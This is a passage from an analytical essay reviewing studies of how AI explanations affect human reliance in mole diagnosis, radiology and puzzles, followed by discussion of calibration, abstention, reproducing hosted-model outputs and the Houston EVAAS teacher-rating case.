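| With GPT-4V's text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The methods have the same order in all three columns. Those that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if they only made the label more persuasive. The overall differences between the methods were not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, GPT-4V's text did more harm than the label alone, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

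Two accounts of the published paper give matching figures. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21% for the written explanations. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) gives the gain and loss as 13.4 and 21.1, and also gives the paper's figure of 14.6 for the bare label.

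The last two columns show that wrong advice lowered accuracy more than right advice raised it, as Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, points out in Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. This doesn't mean that people followed wrong advice more readily, because they were right about 69.7% of the photographs without AI and so had far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. If their unaided accuracy was the same on photographs the AI got right and those it got wrong, the figures for GPT-4V's text amount to correcting about 44% of wrong answers (13.4 out of 30.3) and giving up about 30% of right ones (21.1 out of 69.7). For the bare label, the figures are about 28% and 21%. This conversion is rough, because photographs that fool a network may also be harder for people, but it suggests that participants could tell right advice from wrong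 to some extent, and that the text made them follow both more often.

They would also have done better by copying the AI, which would have given them 83.3% accuracy instead of the 75.8% they averaged with its help. In this experiment, they lost more accuracy by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice.

Most of the improvement in average accuracy came from recognising ordinary moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Half of the photographs were melanomas and the overall gain was about 6 points, so accuracy on melanomas can have risen by only about one point. AI help mainly spared these participants false alarms. That is useful, but most people would hope that an app that looks for cancer would also help them recognise more melanomas.

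Participants were also poor at judging the explanations, which three dermatologists rated for how correct and informative they were. Among the low-quality explanations, GPT-4V's text had a clear advantage over heatmaps and similar photographs when the AI was right. Zewe reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The text rarely invented signs that weren't in the picture. In one case, the network labelled an unusual but benign mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V supported this by noting that the mole's two halves did not match. The description was fair and asymmetry is a real warning sign, so a lay reader had no obvious way to find the mistake. When the AI was wrong, the text also made people's confidence a worse guide to whether they were right.

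The setting was somewhat artificial because participants judged strangers' moles from a single photograph, without knowing the patient's age or whether the mole had changed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have given GPT-4V a confident tone. A more hesitant text might have had a smaller effect.

### Doctors given the same kinds of explanation

In the second, harder half of the study, 153 primary care physicians saw 12 photographs of skin conditions, which could show any of 34 diseases, and typed up to three diagnoses in order of likelihood. The AI's first choice was right about 79% of the time.

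In a study by Xu and colleagues, doctors' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without AI, and their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points with it. Accuracy rose most, by 25.8 points, when doctors saw only the AI's prediction, and least, by 17.7 points, when the prediction came with an explanation written by GPT-4V, though the difference could be due to chance. Wrong predictions barely changed the doctors' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects doctors from misleading explanations.

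The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. Without help, the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could turn very few right answers into wrong ones. The AI was wrong in about 2.5 of each doctor's 12 cases, or about 380 cases in total. If the doctors were as accurate on those as on the rest, they would have got only about 44 of them right without help. Lay people started at nearly 70% accuracy, so theirs could drop much more. The study did not directly compare lay people and doctors on the same task.

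The study does compare doctors with 320 medical students, who did the same task and deferred to the AI more. That comparison is better evidence for the effect of experience, though the difference was fairly small.

The doctors' caution also lowered their accuracy. If they had copied the AI's first choice, they would have been right 79% of the time instead of about 33%. They did make some use of its suggestions further down their lists, since the share of cases in which any of their three diagnoses was right rose from 16.1% to about 60%. In a real consultation, a doctor might well note the AI's suggestion as one possibility and then examine the patient. The experiment couldn't show whether that would have led to the right diagnosis.

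GPT-4V's text helped the doctors in one respect, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This held even when the AI was wrong, the reverse of what happened with lay people. A doctor who knows when she is unsure can refer the patient to a specialist, so this improvement may matter more than a small gain in accuracy.

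### Radiologists reading step-by-step reasoning

Longer explanations appear to have helped a group of radiologists. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each. Each case had a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others got GPT-4's advice, with any mistakes left in, in one of three formats.

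| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no reasoning | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

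The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning lets doctors check the advice and catch mistakes. The figures support this only in comparison with the list of five, where radiologists usually followed a wrong first choice. Radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often with step-by-step reasoning and with a single diagnosis.

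The step-by-step format's advantage over the single diagnosis came partly from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers as well as its explanations, and it got one more of the 20 cases right. Radiologists agreed with correct diagnoses about 90% of the time. When GPT-4 was wrong, they could have been right in at most about 70–75% of those cases. The extra correct answer could therefore account for between 1 and 4.5 points of the 7.2-point difference between the two formats.

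Spitzer and colleagues checked in two ways whether better answers from GPT-4 explained the advantage of step-by-step reasoning. The advantage remained in a statistical model that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. It disappeared when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 94.0%, those with the list 95.8% and those with the single diagnosis 89.6%, and the reasoning had no significant effect. The team points out that this check also discards cases in which the advice made more difference. With only 20 cases to begin with, the experiment can't reliably separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the better answers.

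This result is also hard to compare with the one for moles. The "single diagnosis" averaged 63 words and sometimes paraphrased the case, so the experiment compared brief explanations with long ones. The radiologists gave no answer before they saw the advice, so nobody can calculate what share of their answers they corrected or kept after seeing it. Some of those who "followed" GPT-4 would have made the same diagnosis without it. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, just as the skin AI did better than the doctors and the lay people.

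### Expertise, task and error rate

People with more expertise can compare an explanation with what they already know. This probably explains some of the difference between lay people and doctors, though low scores in the doctors' task make the size of that difference uncertain. Results for specialists are modestly favourable. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, from 2024, dermatologists reported more trust and confidence when the AI explained its labels, but Xu and colleagues note that their diagnoses were not significantly better. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, from 2025, found that balanced accuracy was 2.8 points higher with explanations than with AI alone.

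The task matters at least as much. After the small puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues ran two larger experiments with different people, and chose questions so that the AI was right 60% of the time in both. In the first, 100 people solved visual puzzles. Those who worked alone got 24.6% right, and those with AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The scores with AI help did not differ significantly between people shown the bare answer, a written explanation, a heatmap or a list of probabilities for the possible answers.

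In the second study, 80 people answered verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also read ChatGPT-5's explanation got 72.5%. Those who read ChatGPT-5's explanation agreed with the AI more often when it was right (89.2% against 62.5%) and found the right answer more often when it was wrong (47.5% against 27.5%). They were the only group that did better than the AI. People who read explanations written by experts got 55.5%.

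The groups had only 20 people each. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from the AI's errors, so at least one of them may be a copying mistake. But the contrast between the tasks makes sense, because everything needed to solve a logic question is on the page and a reader can check each step. A written description of a visual pattern is harder to check against the picture, and a lay person reading about a mole's border doesn't know how irregular it has to be to be worrying.

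Earlier experiments also had mixed results. In some of the five that Schemmer and colleagues list, highlighting influential features helped people rely on AI appropriately, while in others it had no effect or made their reliance less appropriate. One of the five tested several kinds of explanation on the same task and found that feature attributions for single cases helped, but examples and counterfactuals made no difference.

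The AI's error rate also affects which kind of explanation comes out ahead. Suppose that the changes in the table for lay people stay the same however often the AI is right, and call the share of photographs it gets right $p$. GPT-4V's text then gives higher average accuracy than the bare label if its extra benefit outweighs its extra harm:

$$(13.4 - 8.6)\,p > (21.1 - 14.6)(1-p), \quad \text{that is, if } p > 0.58.$$

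In the mole experiment $p$ was 0.83, so the more persuasive format performed better. In the hotel-review experiment $p$ was 0.5, and an equally persuasive explanation would have done more harm than good. An experimenter can therefore make the same explanation look helpful or harmful by choosing how many of the AI's mistakes to include.

The changes would not stay the same, since people who see more mistakes become warier. The calculation also treats every error alike, although the woman most needs to avoid errors on melanomas. The threshold for melanomas alone is probably higher than 0.58, because the AI help hardly improved accuracy on them.

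Both medical experiments used models from the GPT-4 generation, and later models have long been better. Better models should make fewer mistakes, so persuasive explanations would mislead people less often. But these models may also explain their remaining mistakes more convincingly, and people who rarely see a mistake may stop checking, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did. Nobody can tell from experiments with GPT-4 which effect is larger.

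*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), an earlier paper from Schemmer's group, found that people did better with explained AI advice than without AI, but no better than with unexplained advice. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference.

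Reviews of medical imaging sound more positive. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that explanations improved clinicians' decisions in 23 of the 34 studies that measured their effect. But this count doesn't show how large the improvements were, and it gives a study of ten doctors the same weight as a study of a hundred. Only six studies looked at safety, and explanations improved it in two and worsened it in two. Many developers never test whether explanations change what clinicians decide. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* examined 20 studies and found none that did.

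### Ways to reduce overreliance

The most common proposal is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which this reduced overreliance, but they note that people may become attached to their first answer and reject good advice. They suspect this is one reason participants in their own experiment corrected so few of their mistakes.

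Xu and colleagues had half of their participants judge each photograph before seeing the AI's output. The other half saw the output first and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was practically the same in both groups, for both lay people and doctors. The researchers still recommend answering first, because seeing the AI's output first increased the share of participants they call "deferential". That share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people, which was not significant, and by 19.0 points among doctors who read GPT-4V's text.

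The measure of deference is flawed because it can count people who ignored the AI as deferential. It counts participants as deferential if they gave no right final answer in any case where the AI was wrong. A lay person who ignored the AI and was right 66% of the time would still get both photographs the AI got wrong incorrect about 12% of the time. A doctor who was right in 11.5% of cases would usually count as deferential even if she had never seen the AI's output. This weakens the study's much-repeated finding that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. Deferential participants were less accurate without AI, but low accuracy alone makes a person more likely to meet the definition. The share of right answers kept avoids this problem because it counts only answers that were right before the advice arrived.

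Answering before seeing the AI's advice may also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. Answering first therefore probably leads people to reject some right advice as well as some wrong advice. Whether this improves their decisions overall depends on how their accuracy compares with the AI's. It seems better suited to an experienced dermatologist than to someone with no experience of identifying melanomas.

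Another approach is to show how uncertain the AI is. In the larger puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people who saw probabilities for all the possible answers recovered from 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for those who read written explanations. The differences between formats narrowly missed statistical significance. On the logic questions, people who saw probabilities were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer.

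Cohen and colleagues also tested a rule that used the AI's answer when its top probability was well ahead of the second, and the person's answer otherwise. The rule would have achieved 69.5% accuracy on the puzzles, compared with 60.5% when people saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. This was calculated afterwards from the same participants' answers, so the rule needs testing on new people. A mole app could use a similar rule and send every uncertain case to a doctor. That would work only if the app's confidence reliably predicted its errors, and it would not catch a melanoma that the app confidently labelled harmless.

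## When an explanation justifies reliance

When Xu and colleagues added a written explanation to the label of a mole, lay people followed both correct and incorrect labels more often. An explanation gives people a reason to believe a label only if they are more likely to find the explanation convincing when the label is correct than when it is incorrect.

### How much a convincing explanation should count

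Suppose the app's labels are right 80% of the time, and the woman finds the explanation convincing for 90% of the right labels and 80% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 labels, she would find the explanation convincing for 72 of the 80 right ones and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Since 72 of the 88 convincing explanations accompany right labels, being convinced should raise her confidence in a label only from 80% to about 82%.

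If the explanations convinced her in only 20% of the wrong cases, 72 of 76 convincing explanations would accompany a right label, which is 95%. In general,

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{convincing})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{convincing})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{convincing} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{convincing} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. The odds that a label is right start at 4 to 1. A ratio of 90/80 raises them to 4.5 to 1, and a ratio of 90/20 raises them to 18 to 1.

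An unconvincing explanation should lower her confidence. In the table, the explanation always convinces her in 90% of the right cases.

| Share of wrong cases in which it convinces her | Chance that the label is right if she is convinced | Chance that the label is right if she is not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 82% | 67% |
| 20% | 95% | 33% |

The increases and decreases balance out. With the explanations in the bottom row, her confidence should rise to 95% for 76 labels in 100 and fall to 33% for the other 24, which averages 80%. Someone who becomes more confident after good explanations but ignores bad ones will be overconfident overall.

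The ratio depends on the reader as well as the explanation, since an explanation that misleads a lay person may not mislead a dermatologist. To measure it, someone has to show explanations to similar readers in cases where the diagnosis is known. The woman can't do this herself because she rarely finds out which labels were wrong. She also has to avoid counting the same information twice. If the explanation only puts into words a confidence score she has already taken into account, it should not change her belief any further.

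Even a large ratio may not change what she should do. In the earlier example with 1% of moles malignant, about one "harmless" label in 940 was wrong. An unconvincing explanation of the kind in the bottom row would multiply the odds of cancer by eight, but the chance would still be only about 0.8%, below both earlier thresholds for seeing a doctor (2% and 9%). After a "suspicious" label, an unconvincing explanation would lower the chance of cancer from 15% to about 2%, so whether she should still go would depend on which threshold she accepts.

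### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They judge success by *complementary performance*, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

Their main example is a maze that an AI classifies as solvable, drawing a path as the explanation. Finding a path may take a long search, but anyone can follow the drawn one and see whether it crosses a wall. A person can quickly accept the AI's good answers and save her effort for the mazes where it failed. The two together can therefore do better than she would alone, even if the AI is less accurate than she is.

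Fok and Weld compiled results for 29 tasks. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in none of the 21 tasks where the explanations did not allow verification. It did happen in the remaining three tasks, but it also happened there without explanations.

The pattern depends on Fok and Weld's own judgement of which explanations allow verification. They decided that written reasons for the answers to logic questions did not allow it, but Cohen and colleagues later found that people who read such reasons for law school admission questions did better than the AI alone.

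An explanation may also allow verification in only one direction. A path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way through. Nor does a path to one of three exits show which exit is closest, and Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each. Similarly, reassuring signs given for a "harmless" label don't rule out harm.

### What checking costs

People may not bother to check an answer even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat this as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In a simple version, a system is right with probability $p$, a check catches a share $d$ of its mistakes, and each mistake caught saves an amount $L$. Checking at a cost of $c$ is then worthwhile if

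$$(1-p)\,d\,L > c.$$

They tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its highlighted path went through a wall. Highlighting the path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, which were hard to solve alone. Written directions such as "left, up, right" gave the same route but worked no better than giving no explanation, presumably because following them took so much effort. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion.

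People also overrelied less when a right answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a check that catches every mistake is worth up to 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one.

Every wrong explanation in these experiments contained a visible mistake, and participants needed no expertise to recognize a wall. The results show that people will use a nearly perfect test if it takes little enough effort. They are much weaker evidence about fluent explanations of a misdiagnosed mole, in which a lay reader would catch few mistakes however hard she tried. The formula also implies that checking becomes less worthwhile as systems improve. If a system is wrong once in a thousand cases instead of once in five, the same check is worth 1/200 as much. A sensible user might then stop checking, unless a mistake would be as serious as a missed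 melanoma.

### Answers that nobody can check

Nobody can verify a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend or a borrower will default until it is too late to use the prediction. Chance also affects the outcome, so even the best possible prediction will sometimes be wrong. Fok and Weld accept that verification has limited use for such tasks.

Explanations can still help with these tasks, because they can provide evidence about whether an answer is right without proving it. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights an imaging flaw outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis, even though she has not shown that the patient is healthy. Fok and Weld discuss this case and describe verification as a matter of degree. This reading makes their theory more plausible but less informative, because it comes close to the claim that explanations help when they help people tell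 right answers from wrong ones.

They think this rarely happens with real explanations. An AI can make a bad decision for a reason that looks credible. It can also give a right answer for a bad reason, and a careful reader may then reject the answer or have to work it out from scratch.

### Appropriate reliance

So far, appropriate reliance has meant following right outputs and overriding wrong ones. Fok and Weld call this *outcome-graded* reliance and object that nobody can apply the standard until the result is known. The standard also treats identical decisions differently. Suppose a lender accepts an AI's prediction that two applicants with the same details will repay. If one repays and the other defaults, then by this standard the lender relied appropriately only in the first case.

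Perfect outcome-graded reliance also does not guarantee good results. Fok and Weld imagine an image classifier that is right only 10% of the time, and two people who can always tell when it is right. When it is wrong, they use their own judgement, which is right 80% of the time for the first person and 50% for the second. Both rely on the AI almost perfectly, but the first is right in 82% of cases and the second in 55%.

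They prefer *strategy-graded* reliance, which is appropriate if the person follows the AI when she should expect it to do better than she would. Someone who is right 60% of the time should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and she does nothing wrong by following it on the rare occasion when it errs.

If a user knows only her own track record and the AI's, she will always follow the one with the better record. She can improve on this by also considering the case in front of her, as a photographer does when she overrides the automatic exposure in snow.

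Comparing accuracy also leaves out how harmful each mistake would be. The app may be better than the woman at judging moles, and both may classify hers as harmless, but a 3% chance of cancer could still be a good reason to see a doctor. A better standard would be the action with the best expected result, given what she can reasonably know. Outcome-graded measures are still useful in experiments, as long as "overreliance" describes what happened and does not imply fault.

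In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), Jessica Hullman and her colleagues compare people's expected results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and separate two kinds of loss. The first comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the second from following it about as often as one should but in the wrong cases. Telling people to trust the AI more or less could reduce the first loss, but only something that helps them recognize the cases in which to follow it could reduce the second.

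### How much an explanation could add

Hullman's group has since applied the same approach to explanations. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, imagine an ideal reader who has the photo and the label, knows how photos relate to disease, and always chooses the action with the best expected result. If $R$ is the expected value of her decision, then

$$R_{\text{photo, label, explanation}} = R_{\text{photo, label}}.$$

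The explanation gives no new information about the mole to a reader who already has the photo and the label, because a program computed it from those two things. If the reader also has all the information available to the model, the label adds no information either.

Real people don't read a photo perfectly, so an explanation may help them notice or use something in it. Guo and colleagues want researchers to estimate how much an explanation could improve decisions before testing it on people. An explanation can add little if the photo could hardly improve the decision, or if people already get most of the useful information from it.

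They reanalysed two earlier experiments in this way. In one, people who had to spot fake hotel reviews captured only about a fifth of the available benefit by themselves. Heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points and showing similar reviews raised it by 8, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlighting contains no information about a review, so it probably helped by making people follow an AI that was better than they were. The real heatmaps may have worked largely in the same way. In the other experiment, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. The explanations added almost nothing to what people had already worked out, and accuracy changed by no more than two points.

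The estimates depend on how harmful each kind of error is assumed to be. In Guo and colleagues' medical example, information such as chest X-rays could improve biopsy decisions by roughly 25% over a policy that ignored it. But they assumed, for illustration, that a biopsy is worthwhile only if disease is more likely than not. A 2% threshold, as in one of the mole examples, could give a very different estimate.

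Guo and colleagues also reject Fok and Weld's claim that explanations must allow verification. They argue that an explanation may prompt people to use information of their own. If the explanation makes clear that the app considered only the photo, for example, the woman might remember that the mole has been bleeding.

### Evidence and explanations

An explanation describes the model, which is different from giving evidence about the thing the model judged. Last year's photo of the mole is evidence of whether it has changed, regardless of how the app used the photo. A biopsy result provides evidence that nobody could compute from the photo, so it could help even someone who reads the photo perfectly.

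In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model had classified each claim as true or false based on two documents, which participants could open on the same screen. Half of its classifications were wrong. Participants chose whether to use the model's classification or do more research.

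| What participants saw besides the documents | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty score | 72.8% | 35.5% | 2.1 |
| With reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 1.9 |
| With reasons for the model's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 2.2 |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so there is no sign that the explanations helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10–28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. Having the documents on the same screen probably made checking easier. But every participant had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much having them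 improved decisions.

People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, describes this as a link with "self-reported reliance". The measure is the same questionnaire, which asked, for example, whether people would feel comfortable acting on the system's information. It did not record whether they followed the verdicts.

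These correlations are small and do not show that reading evidence makes people more cautious. Distrust may instead lead people to read the evidence, as it did for the participant who wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The paper also reports that people with more trust used more of the verdicts overall, but fewer within each of the three groups. These results can hardly both be true when the groups had similar levels of trust, so one set of figures is probably mislabelled.

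Poor evidence can still convince people. Warren and colleagues showed participants documents without the names of their sources, and some participants took statistics in a document as a sign that it was credible. Statistics would help them judge credibility only if reliable documents contained more of them than unreliable ones.

### Faithful, discriminating, checkable and honest

A designer might require an explanation to be faithful to the model, to help its reader tell right outputs from wrong ones, to be checkable by that reader without too much time or effort, and to come from an honest provider. When the reader is deciding whether to rely on a single output, the explanation must meet the second condition. How much the other three matter depends on how it does so.

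Fok and Weld give an example of a faithful explanation that fails to expose an error. An AI wrongly labels a film review positive and highlights the sentences that influenced it most, which praise the special effects. Even if the highlighting is faithful, it draws attention away from the end of the review, where the writer calls the film terrible. Similarly, if a heatmap covers a mole in much the same way whether the label is right or wrong, it cannot reveal a missed melanoma, even if it shows exactly which pixels the network used.

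An unfaithful explanation can also justify reliance. Suppose a language model has memorised that 391 is not a prime number, but explains its answer by writing that 17 × 23 = 391. The multiplication played no part in producing the answer, but anyone can check it, and it proves the answer right. Fok and Weld compare this to how people reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards.

Faithfulness matters when the reader uses the explanation to judge how the model reached its answer. A doctor who sees a heatmap highlighting a flaw outside the lung doubts the diagnosis because she assumes the model relied on that flaw. If the heatmap is unfaithful, she may reject a sound diagnosis, or accept a bad one because the heatmap happens to highlight the lung.

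A user may be able to check an explanation that does not help her tell right labels from wrong ones. The woman can measure her mole and confirm that it is 4 mm wide, as the app says. If that width is as common among missed melanomas as among harmless moles, her check does not support the label. An explanation she cannot check may still help her judge the label. Suppose tests show that heatmaps spread beyond the mole for 80% of wrong labels but only 10% of right ones. She could then treat a spread-out heatmap as a warning without knowing why it is one, but she would have to rely on whoever ran the tests.

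In that case the provider's honesty matters too. Suppose again that an explanation convinces her in 90% of right cases and 20% of wrong ones. A dishonest provider could try five methods that work equally well and show her only the most convincing explanation. If the methods fail independently, at least one will convince her in 67% of wrong cases ($1 - 0.8^5$) and in almost all right ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 4.5 to about 1.5, so a convincing explanation should raise her confidence to only 86%, not 95%. This could happen even if each explanation is faithful. To prevent it, the provider could commit to one method in advance, though an outsider might want proof that the provider had used only that method. The multiplication needs no such safeguard, because it is correct whoever supplies it.

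### Confidence scores and abstention

If a heatmap only serves as a warning, a number could serve the same purpose and be easier to read. If the app's confidence score is *calibrated*, so that labels with a score of 95% are right 95% of the time, the woman can judge whether the chance of cancer is high enough for her to see a doctor.

Calibration alone is not enough. An app that is right 80% of the time and gives every label a score of 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not separate likely mistakes from likely successes, as a useful score or explanation must. The score also has to be calibrated for cases like hers, because an app that is overconfident about dark skin and underconfident about light skin could look well calibrated on average.

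People respond to certainty scores even when the scores are uninformative. Warren and colleagues chose their claims so that the model was right half the time at both high and low certainty. Participants still used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. They could not know that the score was useless for these claims. An app that displays an untested score may therefore do more harm than one that displays none.

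A system can also *abstain*, or give no label, when its confidence is low. Suppose the app's confidence score separates right labels from wrong ones as well as the best explanations did in the first example. If the app gives a label only when the score is high, it labels 76 cases in 100 and gets 95% of them right, with four mistakes. It sends the other 24 to a doctor, including 8 that it would have labelled correctly. Whether this is a good trade depends on how serious the four mistakes are and whether the doctors have time for the extra patients.

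When the system abstains, the woman does not have to judge an explanation, but she also does not learn what the problem is. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues similarly criticize confidence scores and phrases such as "I'm not sure" because they do not show which pieces of evidence conflict, so users cannot resolve the disagreement. Their method generates a written account of the conflict. Warren and colleagues used such accounts as the reasons for uncertainty in their experiment. Some participants found them confusing, and the accounts did not clearly reduce overreliance.

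For the mole app, the reason for the uncertainty could be much simpler. If the photo is blurred, the woman can take another one. If the app was trained on few photos of moles on the sole of the foot, another photo won't help and she should see a doctor. She couldn't tell from a score of 60% which of these to do.

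## Reconstructing a decision and contesting it

Suppose the app labels the woman's mole harmless in March, and in November a dermatologist finds a melanoma there. The photo may have been blurred, the network may have missed a visible sign, or the threshold may have been too high. To find out which, an investigator has to reconstruct the March output, then change the photo, network or threshold one at a time to see which change would have produced "suspicious".

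### What to record

An output depends on more than the photo and the network.

| What to record | For the mole app | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The original photo file and anything the user typed in | A compressed copy has different pixel values |
| Preprocessing | How the app cropped, resized and colour-corrected the photo | The network receives a different picture |
| Model version | The exact weights, since a product name may cover many versions | The investigator tests the wrong network |
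| Prompt and retrieved documents | For a language model, all the text it received, including hidden instructions and old medical notes | A decisive cue may be missing |
| Settings | How much randomness the model uses in choosing words, and the random seed | The rerun may produce different text |
| Threshold | The score at which the app displays "suspicious" | The score does not determine the label |
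| Later rules | For example, a rule that sends every bleeding mole to a doctor | The recommendation may not match the label |
| Human steps | Any change by a reviewer, with the time and the reason | The investigator may blame the network for a person's decision |

Nobody can rerun a human reviewer's judgment, so when reviewers can adjust an assessment, as dermatologists could with SkinVision's, the record has to show what they saw and what they changed.

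An investigator who can reproduce an output has found everything that determined it, so her later tests are informative. Two reruns with different thresholds would have been enough to show why the melanoma's DERM label flipped.

### Why a hosted model may not repeat its output

A *hosted* model runs on a company's servers, and the app sends it the photo over the internet. Jankov and Piernot write in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that businesses using such services often log the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or the later processing.

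Several companies may each hold part of the missing information. The app's maker might know the threshold, a second company might have the weights, and a third might run the servers. The doctor who has to explain the result to the patient may have none of this. Jankov and Piernot also warn that a system tested in spring may behave differently by autumn, because companies update and replace hosted models. Users may not notice if the product's name stays the same.

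The same model can give different outputs for the same input. Language models are designed to pick each token partly at random, unless developers set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely token. Even then, hosted models have often given different answers because of how computers round numbers.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of an addition can affect the result. Suppose that a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

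$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 \to 100 + 0.4 \to 100, \qquad 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) \to 100 + 0.8 \to 101.$$

Real chips keep more digits, but a large network adds thousands of terms at a time, and the chip splits each sum into parts. A different split can change the last digits of the total.

Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab found in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that the split varies mainly because of other users' traffic. A server processes requests in batches, the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes. The output therefore also depends on the traffic at that moment, which nobody records. Many engineers had instead blamed the chip's parallel units for finishing in an unpredictable order.

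Researchers sent one prompt 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then began to diverge. The researchers rewrote the routines for the affected calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The change slowed the system. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

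Rounding matters much less for a network that only produces a score than for a language model. A change in the score's sixth digit flips the label only if the score is almost exactly on the threshold. In a language model, a rounding difference that changes one token can change all the text that follows and sometimes the conclusion.

If the investigator has the right model but can't repeat its output exactly, she can run it many times. Suppose the model labels the March photo harmless in 60 of 100 runs. She can't prove that it did so in March, but she has learned that the woman's label depended largely on chance.

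### The Houston teachers

Teachers in Houston, Texas, went to court over scores they could not reproduce. From the 2011–12 school year, the city's school district rated many teachers partly by how much their students' standardised test results had improved. SAS, a private software company, calculated the scores with a statistical system called EVAAS.

The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes how EVAAS rated teachers. EVAAS compared the average progress of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It divided that score by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, to get an index that placed the teacher in one of five categories. An index from −2 up to −1 meant "below" average growth, and anything under −2 meant "well below". Suppose a teacher's students fell 1.19 points short of the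 average and the standard error was 0.60. Her index would be −1.98, or "below". If they fell 1.21 points short, it would be −2.02, or "well below". A small mistake in the data could change her category.

In 2012 the district made low scores a reason for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective based on these scores. It fell well short of that goal, but between 20% and 25% of those teachers left in each of the next few years the court examined.

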